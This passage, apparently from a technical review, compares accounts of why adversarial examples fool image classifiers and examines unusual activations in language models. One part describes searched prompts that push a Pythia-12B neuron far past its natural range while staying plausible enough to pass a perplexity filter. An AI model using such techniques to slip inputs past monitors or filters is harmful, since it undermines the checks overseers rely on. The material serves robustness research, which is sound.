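Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021), in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, propose a model of how training creates this sensitivity. In their simulation, red and blue training points were arranged like a chessboard on a flat sheet inside a cube. The trained network's decision boundary lay almost along the sheet, dipping just below the red clusters and rising just above the blue ones, rather than separating them with vertical walls as one might expect.

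The dimpled manifold model divides training into a fast phase, in which the decision boundary moves close to the manifold, and a slower phase, in which the boundary forms dimples. A steep slope in the network's output perpendicular to the manifold lets the network be confident about a point only slightly above the boundary, but it also lets a tiny push in that direction carry the point across. In a ResNet50 trained on CIFAR-10, the average distance from test images to the boundary fell quickly in the first few epochs and then leveled off. But the distance was already small at the start, so this only weakly supports the two phases.

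In their experiments on real images, attacks restricted to normal directions needed much smaller changes than attacks restricted to tangent directions. Part of this gap arises because there are many more normal directions than tangent ones. If the manifold has 10 to 100 times fewer dimensions than the image space and the gradient points in a random direction, tangent attacks would need changes about 3 to 10 times larger than normal attacks.

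In the main rival account, Ilyas and colleagues argued in 2019 that attacks exploit *non-robust features*, patterns in real images that predict the class but people don't notice. They made an adversarial example from each image in a training set, labelled it with the wrong class the attack had aimed for, and trained a new network only on these examples. That network still classified many ordinary images correctly.

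Shamir and colleagues try to explain this with dimples. Suppose the first network's boundary runs a distance $\epsilon$ below the cats and $\epsilon$ above the dogs. The attack then moves cats down by $2\epsilon$ and dogs up by $2\epsilon$. If the new network places its boundary $\epsilon$ above the lowered cats (now labelled "dog") and $\epsilon$ below the raised dogs (now labelled "cat"), its boundary matches the first network's. However, a flat boundary halfway between the two groups would also fit the new labels perfectly, and every ordinary image would lie right on it. The explanation therefore needs a reason why training would produce the bent boundary instead, and the only reason offered is that the bent boundary is closer to the training images.

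Attacks on one network often also work on another with a different architecture and different starting weights. Shamir and colleagues call this the main open problem for their model. It is a problem for any account in which off-manifold behaviour is arbitrary, because two networks that keep different random values of $c$ would respond differently to the same push.

Non-robust features would explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks. Suppose a coordinate is 0.01 for every cat and −0.01 for every dog, and nothing else predicts the class. A network that has to output 1 for cats and −1 for dogs learns a weight of 100 for this coordinate, so a change of just over 0.01 flips the answer. Other networks trained on these images learn a similar weight, so the same change flips their answers too. In this case, training did use the direction, even though natural images vary so little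 along it that a dimension estimate would miss it.

The two accounts are compatible. *Discussion and Author Responses*, which defends the features account, accepts that vulnerability can also come from "bugs", such as overfitting to a finite sample, and that the dataset need not be the only cause.

### How many images a classifier confidently assigns to a class

These accounts look at what happens near real images. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, instead study the set of *all* images to which a classifier gives a particular class with a probability above 0.9. To sample from this set, they start with an image of pure noise, in which every pixel value is random, and follow the gradient that raises the class probability until it passes the threshold. They then estimate the dimension of the samples with the participation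 ratio and TwoNN. The TwoNN figures for these samples are lower bounds because of the method's bias in high dimensions:

| Network | Numbers per image | Participation ratio: sampled images | Participation ratio: real images | TwoNN: sampled images | TwoNN: real images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard network, CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | about 3,060 | about 10 | at least 500 | about 20 |
| Most robust networks, CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | about 250 | about 10 | about 150 | about 24 |
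| CLIP, photographs of places | 150,528 | over 135,000 | about 20 | at least 3,450 | about 45 |
| Standard ResNet-50, ImageNet | 150,528 | over 130,000 | about 20 | – | – |

Salvatore and colleagues argue that this gap causes adversarial examples. If the "cat" set fills nearly all of image space, every image is close to some member of it. They illustrate this with a filled $d$-dimensional ellipsoid placed at random in a $D$-dimensional unit cube. Each dimension the ellipsoid lacks adds 1/6 to the expected squared distance from a random point, because the difference between two random numbers from 0 to 1 has variance 1/6. With $D=3072$, the squared distance is about 500 for a low-dimensional ellipsoid and about 50 for a large full-dimensional one.

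They checked the prediction on 18 CIFAR-10 networks, most of which other researchers had trained to resist attacks. They scored each network by its *robust accuracy*, the share of test images it still classified correctly when an attacker could change every pixel value by up to 8/255. Networks with higher robust accuracy had samples that were lower-dimensional and further from the noise they started as. Nearly all samples looked like noise to people, except some from the most robust networks, in the classes with the lowest participation ratios. The paper compares samples from four networks, and in the most robust of these, some images of horses, dogs and deer were recognisable. Those classes had participation ratios of 140, 133 and 80.

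The dimension figures are hard to interpret. A network's output is continuous, so if an image has a probability above 0.9, so does every sufficiently similar image. The set of such images therefore has the full 3,072 dimensions for every network, however robust. Full dimension doesn't imply large volume, since even a tiny ball has full dimension. The estimates describe how widely the samples are spread, which depends on where they started. Pure noise has a participation ratio of nearly 3,072. In the least robust networks, the gradient had to move the noise only a very short way, so the samples were still almost pure noise and a figure near 3,060 was close to inevitable. Starting from images of a single colour would probably give a much lower figure.

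The comparison with real images is also uneven, because photographs of cats are only a small part of what people would recognise as a cat. A photograph with faint noise on every pixel still shows a cat, so the set of images that people would accept as cats has full dimension too.

Even the correlation with robustness may be partly an artifact of the method. If a network's output changes little when pixels change, gradient updates have to alter the noise more before the probability passes 0.9, which replaces more of the random variation with a common pattern. These objections don't affect the simpler finding that, for almost any noise image and any class, a standard classifier assigns that class with high confidence to some image very close to the noise, and that robust classifiers do this much less.

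The number of pixels seems to matter too. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) finds that attacks become easier as images get larger, in both standard and robust networks, and argues that aiming for a particular wrong class adds little difficulty. Larger images are easier to attack partly because tiny changes add up. If a score is a weighted sum of $n$ pixel values, and the weights are equal in size and form a vector of length 1, changing every value by $\epsilon$ can shift the score by $\epsilon\sqrt n$. This is about 55$\epsilon$ for a CIFAR-10 image and 388$\epsilon$ for the larger images in the table.

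### Unusual inputs and unusual activations

All these distances are between images, and an image far from the image manifold can still have an ordinary activation. Suppose an attacker alters a photograph of a cat until its last-layer activation matches that of a photograph of a dog. Although the altered image is unnatural, its activation is natural, so the rest of the computation is the same as for the dog photograph.

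The CLIP experiment is one case where an input is unusual in both ways. CLIP maps images and captions to vectors in the same space, and Salvatore and colleagues searched for images whose vectors had a cosine similarity of at least 0.6 with a caption's vector. Real photographs typically reach about 0.3 with a vague caption that fits them, and white noise reaches about 0.25. The images they found look like noise to people, but their vectors are closer to the caption's than those of real photographs. The search worked equally well for a caption of random letters.

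In language models, a fairly ordinary prompt can also produce an unusual activation. Thompson and colleagues studied a neuron in Pythia-12B that responds to phrases such as "for example" and "i.e.", and more strongly to prompts that combine them. The average cross-entropy of a 12-token piece of text is 3.7. The search found prompts with a cross-entropy of about 4 that raised the neuron's activation 1 to 1.5 units above the highest values in 500 million tokens of text. A filter that rejects only improbable text would let such prompts through.

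### Familiar to which stage of training?

When a model is trained in several stages, it is harder to say whether an activation resembles those seen in training. Developers first train a language model to predict text from the web and other sources (pretraining), then train it further to respond as an assistant (post-training). *From Simulation to Enaction* (Asvin G. and Lindsey, 2026) compares how post-trained models process their own responses and text written by others.

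The main measure is the entropy of the model's next-token prediction, which is near zero when almost all the probability is on one token. In Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, the median entropy was 0.02 on the model's own responses and 1.74 on web text. Chat formatting accounts for some of that difference, but when five models each processed all five models' responses to the same 20 questions, in the same format, every model had its lowest entropy on its own responses.

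They then compared activations at layer 21. For each of eight quantities, such as how improbable the latest token had been, they sorted the activations into bins and averaged each bin to get a curve. When the base model (before post-training) and the post-trained model both processed web text, the curves mostly pointed in similar directions, with cosine similarities of 0.33 to 0.74 for seven of the eight. When the post-trained model processed its own responses instead, the similarities to the base model's curves fell to between −0.06 and −0.38. Most curves kept their shape but had rotated. When they put another model's responses in the same chat format, the curves were also nearly perpendicular to those for the model's own responses, so formatting doesn't explain the rotation.

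This comparison covers a few curves, each centred on its own average, and doesn't measure how far the activations on a model's own text are from those on web text. Some of the rotated directions also have little effect on the output. Steering over a range of 0.93 along the curve for the model's own entropy changed the actual entropy by at most 0.06.

A model can have lower entropy on its own text than on text by others without having been trained on its own text. In OLMo-3 32B, the base model showed no such gap. The gap appeared after supervised fine-tuning, in the assistant's turns, then spread to other formats with preference training and widened with reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning and preference training use example responses that the model being trained didn't generate, so the gap appeared before any training on the model's own responses. Low entropy therefore can't be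 taken as a sign that similar activations occurred in training.

The reverse case is a *prefill*, in which someone else writes the beginning of the model's response. Asvin G. and Lindsey describe a prefilled model as being in "an unfamiliar state". They base this on the higher entropy after an off-topic prefill and on the model's ability to report the prefill when asked, rather than on the distance between activations. In pretraining, however, a model only continues text written by others. The same activation may therefore look ordinary when compared with activations from web text and unusual when compared with activations from the model's own responses.

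### Familiar activations and wrong answers

There is little direct evidence on how quickly accuracy falls as activations move away from those in the training data. The work on adversarial images relates errors to distances between images, and Asvin G. and Lindsey measure entropy without scoring answers. Earlier experiments by Johnston and colleagues come closer, but their detectors didn't single out wrong answers.

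Plotting accuracy against distance from the manifold would be misleading, because unfamiliar questions are often harder. A fairer test would use several wordings of each question, some producing more typical activations than others, and check whether accuracy falls with distance across those wordings.

The experiments on letters give indirect evidence that large gaps can remain between training examples *along* the manifold, so a natural input can be far from any of them. More training images meant fewer errors on the manifold, perhaps because each new image then had a closer neighbour in the training set. But if only six numbers varied, going from 250 to 40,000 images would bring neighbours only about 2.3 times closer ($160^{1/6}\approx2.3$).

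A network can also be wrong on familiar inputs for other reasons. An activation may be typical because the training text often contains the same false claim, or because the input is ambiguous and fits two answers. The handwritten 8 without its tail is still an 8 and lies almost on the manifold, but the classifier gets it wrong.
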